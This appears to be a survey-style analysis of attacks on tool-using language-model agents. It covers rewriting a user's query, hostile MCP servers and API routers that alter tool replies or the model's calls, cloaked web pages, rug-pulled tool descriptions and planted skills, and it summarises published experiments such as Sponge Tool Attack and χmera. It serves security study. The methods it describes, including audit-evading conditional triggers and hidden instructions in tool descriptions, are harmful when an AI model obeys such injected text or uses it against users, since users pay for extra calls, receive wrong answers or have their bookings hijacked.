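# Query rewriting and runtime-response manipulation as attacks on tool-using language-model agents

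## How a tool-using agent works and whose text it reads

Query rewriting and runtime-response manipulation both attack an AI agent by changing the text it works from. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a search service or a command line, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. In query rewriting, an attacker changes the user's request before the model reads it. In runtime-response manipulation, an attacker chooses or alters the text that a tool, server or intermediary sends back, and does so while the agent is working. In a better-known kind of attack, the attacker publishes a text, such as a web page, and waits for an agent to come across it, which requires no control over the user's request or the responses sent at runtime.

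### A hotel booking, step by step

A tool-using agent works in a loop. It calls a language model, tells the model which tools it may use, executes the tool calls the model returns and feeds the results back to the model (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). For example, a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights from 12 March, at most €150 a night with free cancellation. This request is the query, *q*.

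The agent's program sends the model a text containing standing instructions from the company that built the agent, a list of available tools with a description of each, and then the query *q*. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, call this step prompt assembly and include the earlier conversation and the current permissions among its inputs. Suppose the agent has three tools: `search_hotels`, `get_hotel` and `book_hotel`.

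A language model only produces text, so it cannot search for anything itself. It writes a call, *a*₁, that names a tool, `search_hotels`, and gives the arguments: Lisbon, 12 March, two nights and a maximum price of €150. The agent's program sends the call to a travel company's server and gets back a tool reply, *r*₁, listing three hotels at €118, €132 and €145. The program adds *a*₁ and *r*₁ to the text and runs the model again. The list has no cancellation terms, so the model writes *a*₂ to request the details of the cheapest hotel, and *r*₂ shows a non-refundable rate. The model then writes *a*₃ to check the €132 hotel, and *r*₃ shows free cancellation until 10 March. The model books that hotel with *a*₄, and *r*₄ contains a confirmation number. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

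Write M for the model and *c* for the standing instructions and tool list. Leaving aside the randomness with which models usually pick their words, each decision is

*a*ₜ₊₁ = M(*c*, *q*, *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

and the run as a whole leaves a trajectory, τ = (*a*₁, *r*₁, *a*₂, *r*₂, …), which in the example has four calls and four replies. The query is an input to every decision, so a change to *q* at the start bears on the entire run. A reply is an input to every decision after it. Unless the program trims the history, a false price in *r*₁ is still part of the input when the model writes *a*₄. And the model has nothing to hold that price against, because it never sees the hotel or the booking site, only the replies.

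### Servers, skills and routers

The travel company has to offer its tools in a form that the agent's program can use. The common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI services. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project said, when it announced the newest version, that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

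An MCP server is a program that offers tools and can run on the user's machine or remotely. The agent's program requests a list of these tools and receives each one's name, prose description and argument specification. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application fetches the tools of every connected server and combines them into one registry for the model. Whenever the model chooses a tool, it therefore reads the travel company's descriptions in the same input as those from the user's email server. The user often reads neither in full. Song and colleagues note that the model receives the whole description while the user sees a simplified version.

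Anyone can write such a server. *MalTool* (2026) describes an ecosystem in which developers build tools and platforms distribute them to users. Song and colleagues report that by June 2025 three popular platforms listed more than 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 MCP servers, after what the researchers call a rudimentary audit.

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. For the hotel booking, it might be a page on business travel that tells the agent to compare prices with city tax included and to avoid non-refundable rates. A skill is meant to direct what the agent does, whereas a tool description is only meant to explain what a tool does, so an agent that follows a skill's instructions is using the skill as intended, whoever wrote them. An optional MCP extension now lets agents find and load skills through MCP too.

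The remaining intermediary is the API router, a service that sits between the agent and the companies that run the models. It accepts the agent's requests, forwards them to one of several model providers and relays the answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists its attractions for developers, including lower cost, simpler handling of access keys and a fallback when a provider fails. Xie and colleagues explain that web encryption protects a connection between two endpoints, but a router splits the path into two connections, one from agent to router and another from router to provider. The router therefore holds the whole exchange in plain text and can read and rewrite every field. The agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, add that no provider enforces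 cryptographic integrity between the agent and the model, which would expose such changes.

The hotel run thus draws on text from a good many hands:

| Text in the hotel run | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company that built the agent | Before the run |
| Tool names and descriptions | The developer of each MCP server | Before the run, though the server can change them later |
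| Skill | Its author, often a stranger to the user | Before the run |
| Query *q* | The user | At the start |
| Calls *a*₁ to *a*₄ and the final message | The model | During the run |
| Replies *r*₁ to *r*₄ | The travel company's server | During the run, after each call arrives |
| Hotel blurbs and guest reviews inside a reply | Hotels and guests | Usually long before the run |

A guest review reaches the model inside *r*₂, as does the server's own text. But the guest wrote the review months ago, without knowing who would ask for what, while the server composes *r*₂ after receiving *a*₂.

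### What MCP guarantees about a reply

MCP's maintainers released a large revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. The specification uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations.

The Model Context Protocol requires every reply to carry the identifier of the request it answers, so the agent's program can match *r*₃ to *a*₃. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may also publish an output schema, which describes the shape of its results, and must then follow it. Clients, the components of the agent's program that communicate with servers, should check that the results match the schema. This check can confirm that a price is a number but not that it is the correct price, and the server also writes the schema.

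The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers little assurance about where a reply came from. A server should state its name and version in each result, but the protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that this information is self-reported and unverified, and that nobody should rely on it for security decisions. MCP relies on the encryption of the underlying connection to protect replies in transit. This keeps outsiders from altering a reply between two endpoints, but it does not protect against a dishonest server or a proxy that is itself an endpoint. In May 2026 the NSA observed that the protocol does not address message integrity and recommended adding cryptographic signatures to the messages themselves. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists stricter rules in the July revision for authorization, the procedure by which a client gains access to a server, but no signatures on tool replies. Even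 a signature would only show that the travel company sent *r*₃ and that nobody changed it on the way, not that the price in it is true.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to sanitize their outputs and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. The mandatory step therefore falls to the server, which is the component an attacker would be running. The specification's overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves that work to those who build on it.

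The July revision restricts how a server may vary its list of tools. The list may change over time and may depend on the caller's access rights, but a server must not vary it from one connection to the next. No such rule covers tool replies, and none could, since a search tool has to return different results for different searches. A server can also answer a call by requesting more input instead of returning a result. For example, a call to `book_hotel` might return a form asking the user for a passport number.

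The new version keeps no session between calls, so to keep track of a half-finished booking, a server returns a short string called a handle, which the model copies into its next call. Kale (2026), who builds such systems, objects in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can then misuse the handle. The specification's guidance addresses part of this problem. Where users log in, the server should check on every call that the caller has a right to the handle. Without logins, anyone who has the string can control the booking.

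### Data, instructions and plain falsehoods

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's query, tool descriptions and tool replies as one sequence, and the next word it produces depends on the whole sequence. A database, by contrast, can receive commands and data separately. For example, when a booking system looks up a guest this way, the database will not run the guest's name as a command, whatever characters it contains. Developers label the parts of a model's input and train models to give a user's words more authority than a tool's. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a tool's text but cannot rule it out, because the labels are only more input and the model's tendency to respect them is learned.

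A strict rule against acting on tool replies would not help either, since agents need to act on them. For example, if the model sends a check-in date that has already passed, the server returns an error explaining that the date must be in the future. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct itself. The error is effectively an instruction, even though it isn't phrased as one, and a good agent follows it.

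Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text through the user's input, usually because the attacker is the user and wants the model to drop its standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the agent reads while working, such as a guest review containing an instruction for booking assistants to prefer that hotel. The user may be honest, and the attacker may never interact with the agent. In one scenario in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the attacker only has to alter a document in the agent's knowledge base and wait for the agent to process it.

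Query rewriting fits neither term neatly. The altered words arrive where the user's words belong, as in a direct injection, but the user doesn't know about them. They also may not look like an injection. If someone changes €150 to €250 in *q*, the model receives an ordinary request and carries it out. Hostile tool replies can also fit more than one category. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) classifies prompt injection as input manipulation and MCP exploits as protocol weaknesses, but an instruction inside an MCP reply is both.

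A reply can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. Suppose the travel company earns a higher commission on the €145 hotel, and *r*₃ falsely lists the €132 hotel as non-refundable. The model reasons correctly from the information it has, asks about the more expensive hotel and books it. A filter that searches replies for commands finds none, and the reply fits its schema. MCP recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call, but a user asked to confirm a €145 room with free cancellation has no reason to refuse. A second source for the same fact, such as the hotel's own website, would expose the lie, but the agent has one only if somebody provided it.

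### Where the text can change

A chat interface, browser extension or router between the user and the model can alter the query *q*, while the user still sees the original words on the screen.

The server writes each reply that the agent receives from a tool, and can tailor it to the call it has just received. A proxy between the server and the agent can alter an honest server's replies in the same way if it handles the traffic unencrypted.

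A router between the model and the agent can replace *a*₄ after the model has written it, so that the agent's program books a different hotel from the one the model chose. This is not prompt injection, because the replacement does not affect what the model writes. The router can usually also reach *q* and the earlier replies, because agents commonly send the whole history back to the model at every step.

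Tool descriptions, skills, web pages and guest reviews can contain an attacker's text from the day they are published. If that text is not changed later, the attacker had to choose the wording before the user typed *q* and cannot revise it when the agent does something unexpected.

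## Three kinds of attacker: control of the query, of the reply, or of a published text only

How far an attacker can steer the hotel run depends on what the attacker knows when choosing the words. An attacker who rewrites the query has read the user's request, and one who runs the travel company's server has read the agent's calls up to that point. An attacker who posted a guest review before the run has read neither and had to guess what users would want.

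### What each attacker sees and when each one acts

A rewriter replaces the query *q* with *q̃* = R(*q*), and the agent runs on *q̃* with its model, tools and standing instructions unchanged. Li and Wang (2026), in *Sponge Tool Attack*, study a rewriter that must preserve the request's meaning while making the agent take more steps. The attacker can inspect the agent's internals but not change them, and can first send trial queries and keep the rewriting strategies that work. During the victim's run, the rewriter acts once, before the first call, and has no influence over the replies that follow.

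A hostile server chooses each reply from the calls it has received:

*r*ₜ = S(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Even if the agent uses other servers, S depends only on the calls it sends to this one. S is normally a program that the attacker wrote in advance, so the attacker doesn't have to intervene during the run. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a server whose program chooses among three replies: a progress notice that prompts another call, a request to correct an incomplete call, and the true result, which it releases only after a set number of valid calls. Their attacker does not alter the user's query, the agent's prompts or any retrieved documents, and the attack begins only once the agent has called the tool for ordinary reasons.

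A publisher controls only one text, *p*, which is fixed before any task exists. *Convergent Detour Hijacking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most restricted version of this attacker, a publisher who adds a single skill to an agent's library. This publisher cannot read the victim's prompts, the tool replies or the state of a run, cannot alter other people's skills, and cannot interact with a session after publication.

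| | Rewriter | Hostile server | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | A place between the user and the model, such as a browser extension or router | A server that the user has connected and the model chooses to call | A page, review or skill that an agent will read |
| Knowledge of the task | The whole query | The calls sent to this server, with their arguments | Guesses about likely tasks |
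| Last chance to choose the words | Before the first call | At every reply | At publication |
| What a reviewer can inspect | The original and rewritten queries, if somebody logged both | Replies to test calls, and the code if the server runs locally | The whole text |

Some of these kinds of access are harder to get than others. Li and Wang's attacker can only send queries to the agent, so the attacker is a user and the victim is the company that pays for the computing. To rewrite someone else's query, an attacker also needs access to the path between that person and the model.

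A hostile server works only if users install it and models select it, two of the conditions that *MalTool* sets out for malicious tools. Getting such a server listed is easy. Song and colleagues submitted one to the listing platforms Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama, and all three accepted it without a warning, even though its README file openly described its malicious behaviour. Somebody must also install a skill, whereas posting a guest review requires only an account on the booking site.

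The attackers differ in what they know as well as how much. A rewriter learns at once that the user wants free cancellation, but the travel company's server does not, because *a*₁ contains only the city, dates and maximum price. Once the model receives the non-refundable terms of the €118 hotel and requests details of the €132 one, the server's program can infer that cancellation terms matter and adjust *r*₃. By then, the rewriter can no longer act on what it learned.

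### Why a server can do at least as much as a publisher in the same place

Suppose a publisher's text *p* reaches the agent as the reply to a certain call. Now put a hostile server in that place and give it the same tasks. Let V(S) be the probability that the attacker reaches the goal when the server follows rule S. One possible rule, S*ₚ*, returns *p* whatever the calls contain. The agent then receives exactly what the publisher would have sent, so V(S*ₚ*) is the publisher's probability of success. Since S*ₚ* is one of the rules the server could follow,

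max V(S) ≥ V(S*ₚ*)

and this holds for every text *p*, including the best one.

The server can often do strictly better by choosing its reply after reading *a*₁. If *a*₁ contains a maximum price of €150, the server can quote €149 for a room that usually costs €90. A hotel that fixed its price beforehand would have to guess each guest's limit, and a price of €149 would lose every guest whose limit is €120.

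The argument depends on the text arriving in the same place. A server sending replies may still be unable to do everything a skill can, because an agent loads a skill in order to follow its instructions and may give a tool reply less authority. The argument also compares the best rules available, and a real attacker may write a bad one. It does not rank servers against rewriters, because a rewriter can change the user's own words but cannot respond to *a*₃, and the reverse is true of a server.

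A published text can still do more harm than a hostile server, even if it succeeds less often, because it may reach many more agents. For example, a hypothetical server that handles 200 sessions and succeeds in 90% of them causes 180 bad outcomes, while a malicious review that 100,000 agents read causes 1,000 if it succeeds 1% of the time. An honest, popular tool can also include the review in its replies, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything.

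*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) cites two scans of the crawled web that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for an AI reader. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models that the researchers tested mostly ignored them. This suggests that such texts have real reach, but that those now in circulation have a low success rate per reading. A hostile server that became popular would have both the reach and the ability to adapt its replies.

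### What an audit can find

Suppose a server misbehaves in a fraction *f* of its sessions, at random, and an auditor runs *k* independent test sessions. Each session looks clean with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them look clean with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of seeing at least one bad session is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

For *f* = 0.01 and *k* = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so the auditor will more likely than not pass a server that attacks one user session in a hundred. Reaching 95% takes 299 sessions, or nearly 3,000 if *f* = 0.001. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* clean sessions.

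Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the auditor recognises misbehaviour on sight and that the server treats test sessions like any others. The *f* in the formula has to be the rate in the auditor's sessions, and an attacker can make that zero. In the router tests by Liu and colleagues, two of the routers that injected malicious code did so only under certain conditions. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an article on those tests, one router behaved normally for its first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents that were running without human approval on Rust or Go projects. An auditor would have found nothing by sending the first router 50 requests, or by sending the second any number of requests from Python projects.

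Retesting may not help either, as web researchers found when they caught network operators inserting false content into traffic. According to *Website-Targeted False Content Injection by Network Operators* (2016), the injections usually lasted one to three days, and resending the requests that had triggered them did not reproduce any of them.

If the server runs on the user's machine, a reviewer can read its program and look for such conditions directly. With a remote server, the reviewer has only its behaviour and what its developer publishes about it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) criticises an earlier large survey for analysing only registry entries and never contacting a running server. It reports behavioural tests on 414 of 640 confirmed servers. Such tests can find faults that a registry entry does not show, but they cover only a sample of a server's behaviour.

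A single reading covers all of a fixed text, but the reader may still miss what it does. Some of the text may be invisible on the screen. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists zero-width characters among the ways to hide instructions in a tool description that a model will still read. The reader may also see every word and find nothing wrong. For example, the skill in *Convergent Detour Hijacking* contains instructions for extra checks that each look reasonable but together only waste work.

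A reviewer has to run agents on a fixed text to learn its effect, and more than once, because models vary in their answers. But these runs use the same text that victims will receive, and the publisher cannot change it for the review.

### Cases near the line

Several attacks combine text the attacker wrote beforehand with something that happens during the run. Most of these can be classified by whether the attacker, or a program acting for the attacker, can still affect the text after the victim's task has begun.

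A poisoned web page counts as a published text when an uncompromised tool fetches it during the run, because the author wrote it earlier and the tool passes it on unchanged. This holds only if every visitor gets the same page. A website can recognise an agent by the name its software declares, its network address or its behaviour, and serve it a different page, a practice known as cloaking. The site's owner then controls a reply at runtime, even if they only choose between two pages prepared in advance.

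In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a site that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents an instruction to authenticate with a secret stored on the user's machine. The coding agent Cursor followed the instruction with each of the three models he tried. A reviewer who opened the page in a browser would have seen harmless text and approved it.

Chen and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, first as an ordinary browser and then under the name ChatGPT-User. The agent received the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. An altered page is not necessarily an attack, and they found that content written only for agents was rare. Still, a reviewer of web content needs to fetch it as an agent would.

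**A tool description that changes after approval** is called a rug pull. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial data, with the same name and version number. Clients typically do not fetch and check the full definition again at each call. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that MCP has no way to pin a description to the version somebody audited.

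If a tool description's new wording is in place before the victim's task begins and is the same for everyone, it still counts as a published text, even though nobody reviewed the change. If the server changes the wording during a session, the attack is runtime manipulation. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrates this with a test server that returned an altered description the second time the client asked for its tool list, after the user had approved the original. No protocol message signalled the change. A client could detect either kind of change by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and comparing it each time. This does not work for tool replies, which are supposed to differ from call to call.

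A publisher who puts conditional instructions in a fixed text still lacks a server's ability to adapt its replies to each request. A skill may contain one procedure for business trips and another for family holidays, so the agent appears to get advice tailored to its task, but the model does the tailoring. A reviewer can read every branch, and the publisher cannot add one in response to an unforeseen request. Liu, Li and colleagues likewise allow their fixed skill to contain conditions but not to adapt to what happens during a run.

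An attacker who publishes a skill with a companion script controls the reply as well as the published text. The attack in *Clawdrain* (2026) pairs a skill's instructions with a script that reports progress to the agent as it works. The attacker wrote the script before publication, but its output is a tool reply produced during the run, just like a hostile server's. Unlike a remote server's code, the script comes with the skill, so a reviewer can read it. But if the script fetches its replies from the attacker's own machine, the reviewer can't see what produces them.

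**A page script that changes the tool list** also acts at runtime, though it need not touch any reply. WebMCP is a protocol that lets a website offer tools to a visiting agent. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and uses it to replace or add tools during a session. The attacker chooses which tools the model sees and when. The timing mattered a great deal in the paper's experiments.

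**A router that rewrites the model's output** changes the model's response rather than a tool's reply. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that replace a call such as *a*₄ before the agent's program executes it. This counts as runtime-response manipulation because the router alters text on its way back to the agent's program.

Training the model to resist injected instructions does not help, because the attacker does not need to persuade the model of anything. A router can usually also reach the query *q* and the tool replies, so it can combine the powers of a query rewriter and a hostile server.

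### Where published papers draw the line

Papers about resource-wasting attacks mostly define the attacker by what it can control. Li and Wang's attacker can change the query but not the tools, while Zhou and colleagues' attacker controls the tool server but not the query. Liu, Li and colleagues distinguish their work from both because their attacker only publishes text and can neither access queries nor control runtime responses.

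Researchers more often classify prompt injection by where the text enters than by what the attacker controls. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. It assumes that the attacker cannot modify the tools themselves, which excludes hostile server operators.

The introduction to *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes content and waits for an agent to fetch it. The paper's formal threat model is wider because it doesn't require the attacker to write the content in advance. It gives the attacker control over content in tool results, but not over the system prompt, the user's turn or the tool definitions. It therefore also covers a server that composes its replies on the spot, which doesn't fit the introduction's description.

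Two papers on MCP classify attacks by component. One of them, *MCPTox* (2025), separates poisoned tool descriptions, which influence the model before it calls any tool, from poisoned outputs, which arrive after a call. This distinction differs from the one between fixed and runtime text, because fixed text such as an old guest review can arrive in an output, and a server can rewrite a description mid-session.

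Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, give their attacker full control of a server's code and documentation and sort the attacks by whether they use a tool's description, its internal logic or its output. An attack through the description may require only the ability to publish that text, even though this attacker can do more.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's own task, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that the attacker plants the text before the run and cannot see the exact request, follow the agent's reasoning or intercept its calls. They trust the tools and distrust only some of the content the tools return. But they define injection by the source's authority. Planted content is an injection if it tries to settle a decision that its source has no right to settle, while a false statement from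 a source with that right is misinformation.

By that definition, the travel company's lie about the €132 hotel in *r*₃ would be misinformation if the user had left cancellation terms to the company, and an injection if the user had told the agent to rely on the hotel's own website. In both cases the server sends the same words and has the same power to adapt them, so a definition based on authority cannot replace one based on control.

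*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives one attacker all three kinds of control: the attacker can send the agent adaptive messages, influence the external content it reads and control a service that returns data to it. That may be realistic for a personal assistant that is always running and deals with many parties. But an overall success rate under this threat model cannot show how much an attacker could achieve with a published text alone.

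## Laboratory experiments on rewriting the user's query

In experiments, researchers have rewritten users' queries either to make an agent do unnecessary work while still answering correctly or to make a model give a wrong answer.

### Sponge Tool Attack

Li and Wang designed Sponge Tool Attack to make an agent do unnecessary work. It uses three language models besides the victim's. The first, the rewriter, receives a request and a list of the agent's tools and rewrites the request. The victim agent runs on the new version while the attacker counts its tool calls. The second model, the judge, compares the result with the original request and the best version so far, and writes a few sentences of advice on how to make the same task take more calls. The rewriter tries again with this advice and up to three earlier successes in its input.

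This loop runs for 15 rounds on each of 17 practice requests. The third model then condenses the successful rewrites into eight general strategies, called the policy bank. One policy adds a check of the final answer against a known rule. In a real attack, the rewriter picks a policy that suits the new request and rewrites the request once, with no further trials. All three roles ran on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, so the attack needs little compute.

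The score for each rewrite trades extra calls against loss of meaning:

*R* = 5 × *K*/*K*ₘₐₓ − 5 × (1 − cos)/2

*K* is the number of tool calls in the run, and *K*ₘₐₓ is the maximum allowed. An embedding model turns each of the two requests into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 for identical texts and can fall to −1.

Suppose the original request takes 3 calls and the limit is 15. Its score is 5 × 3/15 = 1, with no penalty because nothing has changed. A rewrite that takes 6 calls earns 5 × 6/15 = 2, minus the penalty. Li and Wang count a rewrite as successful if it beats the original's score, so here the penalty must stay below 1, which means a cosine above 0.6. With a penalty of 0.87 the score is 1.13, a narrow success. Under a limit of 40, the same three extra calls earn only 0.375 points, and the cosine has to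 stay above 0.85. (When building the policy bank under the 15-call limit, the researchers dropped requests that already took 3 calls or more, since these left less to gain.)

The attack was tested on 1,775 examples from 13 datasets, covering visual puzzles, mathematics, science, medicine and general assistant tasks. For each dataset, the agents had two to five of 12 tools, such as web search, a Python interpreter and an image captioner. The tests used six victim models and four agent frameworks, the software that runs the agent's loop. The averages below come from the default framework, OctoTools, and exclude requests that reached the limit even without an attack. The cosines are calculated from the published penalties.

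| Victim model | Extra calls, limit 15 | Extra calls, limit 40 | Penalty at limit 15 (cosine) | Rise in runs that reach the 15-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.03 | 1.16 | 0.72 (0.71) | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.36 | 1.87 | 0.87 (0.65) | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.38 | 0.88 | 0.97 (0.61) | 5.3 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.85 | 1.44 | 0.89 (0.64) | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.13 | 1.65 | 0.91 (0.64) | 13.4 points |
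| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.33 | 3.57 | 0.70 (0.72) | 26.5 points |

Qwen2-VL-7B made an average of 3.33 extra calls, probably because about a quarter of the runs went all the way to the limit while most of the others hardly changed. The share of runs that reached the limit rose by 26.5 percentage points. If each of those runs gained 12 calls, they alone would add 0.265 × 12 = 3.2 to the average. Both rewrites that the paper prints in full raised the number of calls from 1 to 15.

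The results for the 40-call limit are harder to interpret. The share of Qwen2-VL-7B's runs that reached the limit rose by 24.2 percentage points, but the average number of calls per run rose by only 3.57. If both figures describe the same runs, either the runs that newly reached 40 calls had already used about 25, or other runs became shorter.

Accuracy barely changed under attack when Li and Wang measured it for two models in each of the four frameworks. It fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points in seven of the eight comparisons and rose by 0.9 points in the other. Without an attack, these agents answered only 41% to 53% of the questions correctly, so an operator watching the error rate would be unlikely to notice the change. Li and Wang also conclude that stronger frameworks are affected more. The scores for Qwen2-VL-7B do rise with framework strength, from 2.17 to 2.99, but those for GPT-4o-mini (1.35,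 1.72, 1.49 and 1.61, in the same order) show little trend.

*OverServe* (2026), a later paper on a different cost attack, also found a modest effect when it tested a four-round version of Sponge Tool Attack on agents built on Qwen and Sonnet models. On other tasks (text merging and messaging, with a limit of 40 turns), the attacked agents made less than twice as many tool calls as usual.

### Does the rewritten request mean the same?

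Li and Wang take a penalty below 1 as a sign that a rewrite has largely kept its meaning. Solving the penalty formula for the cosine gives

cos = 1 − 2 × penalty/5

so Gemma-3-27B's 0.87 corresponds to 1 − 0.348, or about 0.65. A cosine of 0.65 suggests that two texts are about the same subject, which is a good deal weaker than asking for the same thing. The measure can also err in both directions. If someone changes €150 to €250 in the hotel request, nearly every word stays the same and the cosine should remain high, but the user may pay €100 a night more. A long list of additional checks would lower the cosine even if the agent ended up booking the same hotel.

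The definition of success also allows a rewrite to change the query's meaning. A rewrite that takes a run from 1 call to 15 gains 4.67 points, so it counts as a success even at a cosine of −0.8. In one successful example from the paper, a question about the angles in a figure became a demand for several cross-checked derivations, including one that treats part of the figure as a circular arc. The rewritten query used all 15 calls at a cosine of 0.41, which gave a penalty of 1.47. The judge's feedback described the drift as substantial and then suggested adding three different geometric models.

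The accuracy results are better evidence. If most rewrites had asked a different question, the agents would likely have given many more wrong answers, so the right answer probably stayed the same in most cases.

The request itself did change. In one of the two examples printed in full, the rewrite keeps a multiple-choice question on kernel regression, a statistical method, and all ten of its options. It adds instructions to identify the relevant assumption, check it against established theory and confirm that the chosen option fits. The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.97. The rewriter's instructions prohibited explicit requests for verification or cross-checks, but both printed examples contain them. An agent that makes more calls in response is following the request it received, and anyone who compared the two versions would see the added lines.

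### Who pays for the extra calls

In Li and Wang's threat model, the attacker is a user and the platform bears the cost. Later work, including *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, instead treats the attack as rewriting a victim's query. The harm differs, but the agent receives the same text in both cases, so the measured increases apply to both.

If the attacker is the user, the platform loses money only where it charges a flat fee or nothing, because under per-call pricing the attacker pays for the extra calls. This attacker also has little need to preserve a question's meaning, since nobody is waiting for the answer, and could run up the platform's costs by submitting harder questions instead. Rewriting disguises the attack by making the requests look like ordinary ones that happen to take many calls. The paper does not compare the attack with plain heavy use, which would show how much this disguise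 helps.

If an attacker rewrites an honest user's query, the user waits longer and, on a metered service, pays for the extra calls. Keeping the answer correct matters a great deal to the attacker, because a wrong answer might lead the user to look for the cause.

### χmera: wrong answers to factual questions

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, studied an attacker who tampers with other people's questions. The user honestly wants a fact, and a component on the way to the model, such as a browser extension, adds text to the question. The attacker does not touch the answer. The researchers call the attack χmera and tested three versions of it:

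- The α version adds a short instruction to answer wrongly. It requires no knowledge of the subject.
- The β version puts a false statement about the subject before the question. For a question about who won the Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes, the statement credits Marie Curie instead of Barbara McClintock.
- The γ version puts an unrelated statement before the question, for example one about Sherlock Holmes.

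The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of three public collections, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a sentence containing the right answer and then swapped that answer for a wrong one of the same kind, such as Spain for Portugal. The γ version used a sentence written for another question. Seven models answered from memory, without tools or documents, in one to three words. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly without an attack, and an attack succeeded if the response did not contain the correct answer.

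The table gives success rates averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Instruction (α) | False fact (β) | Unrelated fact (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 30% | 18% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 50% | 22% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 76% | 65% | 39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Average | 55% | 43% | 26% |

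The β results are less alarming than they look. For GPT-4o, a false statement about the subject did no more damage than an irrelevant one, and for LLaMA-3-8B it did less. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the attack. Fastowski and colleagues selected the questions at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer, but ran the attacks at each model's default temperature, where answers vary. Taking the most common of ten answers removed some of this variation, but the accuracy results include no unattacked run at the default temperature, so readers cannot subtract the errors that would have happened anyway. But for Phi-3.5-mini, the false statement succeeded more than twice as often as the irrelevant one, and ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

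The 85% success rate for GPT-4o-mini mostly measures how often the model follows an instruction to give a wrong answer. Fastowski and colleagues hypothesize that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to corrupt in this way. When they asked for an alternative answer instead of a wrong one, the average success rate fell from 55% to 26%, and the rate for GPT-4o-mini fell from 85% to 23%. Answers given under attack also tended to be less certain, and the researchers used this to build a detector.

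χmera tests a single decision by a model that cannot look anything up, so its results may not carry over to agents, which can. If a rewriter adds to the hotel request that the €132 hotel is non-refundable, the agent can still call `get_hotel` and read in *r*₃ that cancellation is free. It might also believe the query and never make that call. χmera's results don't show which is more likely.

Added instructions are harder for an agent to check, because it can use a tool to look up a hotel's terms but not what the user originally asked for. I therefore expect the α results to carry over to agents better than the β results, but this needs to be tested with tools.

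### Changed queries in retrieval systems

Retrieval systems are one step closer to agents. They search a collection of documents for passages related to a question and give them to the model along with the question. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes rewriting by a language model as a routine step in such systems, since a reworded question often matches the documents better. Because this step is meant to change the user's words, a changed query is not suspicious in itself, even when an attacker has taken over the step.

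In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker can add the same short text to every query, through a compromised plugin, proxy or similar software, and can plant a few passages in the document collection. The added text contains an instruction and a question the attacker has chosen. Each planted passage opens with that question and argues for a wrong answer to it. The retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query, so the added question brings up the planted passages whatever the user asked, and the attacker doesn't have to read the user's question.

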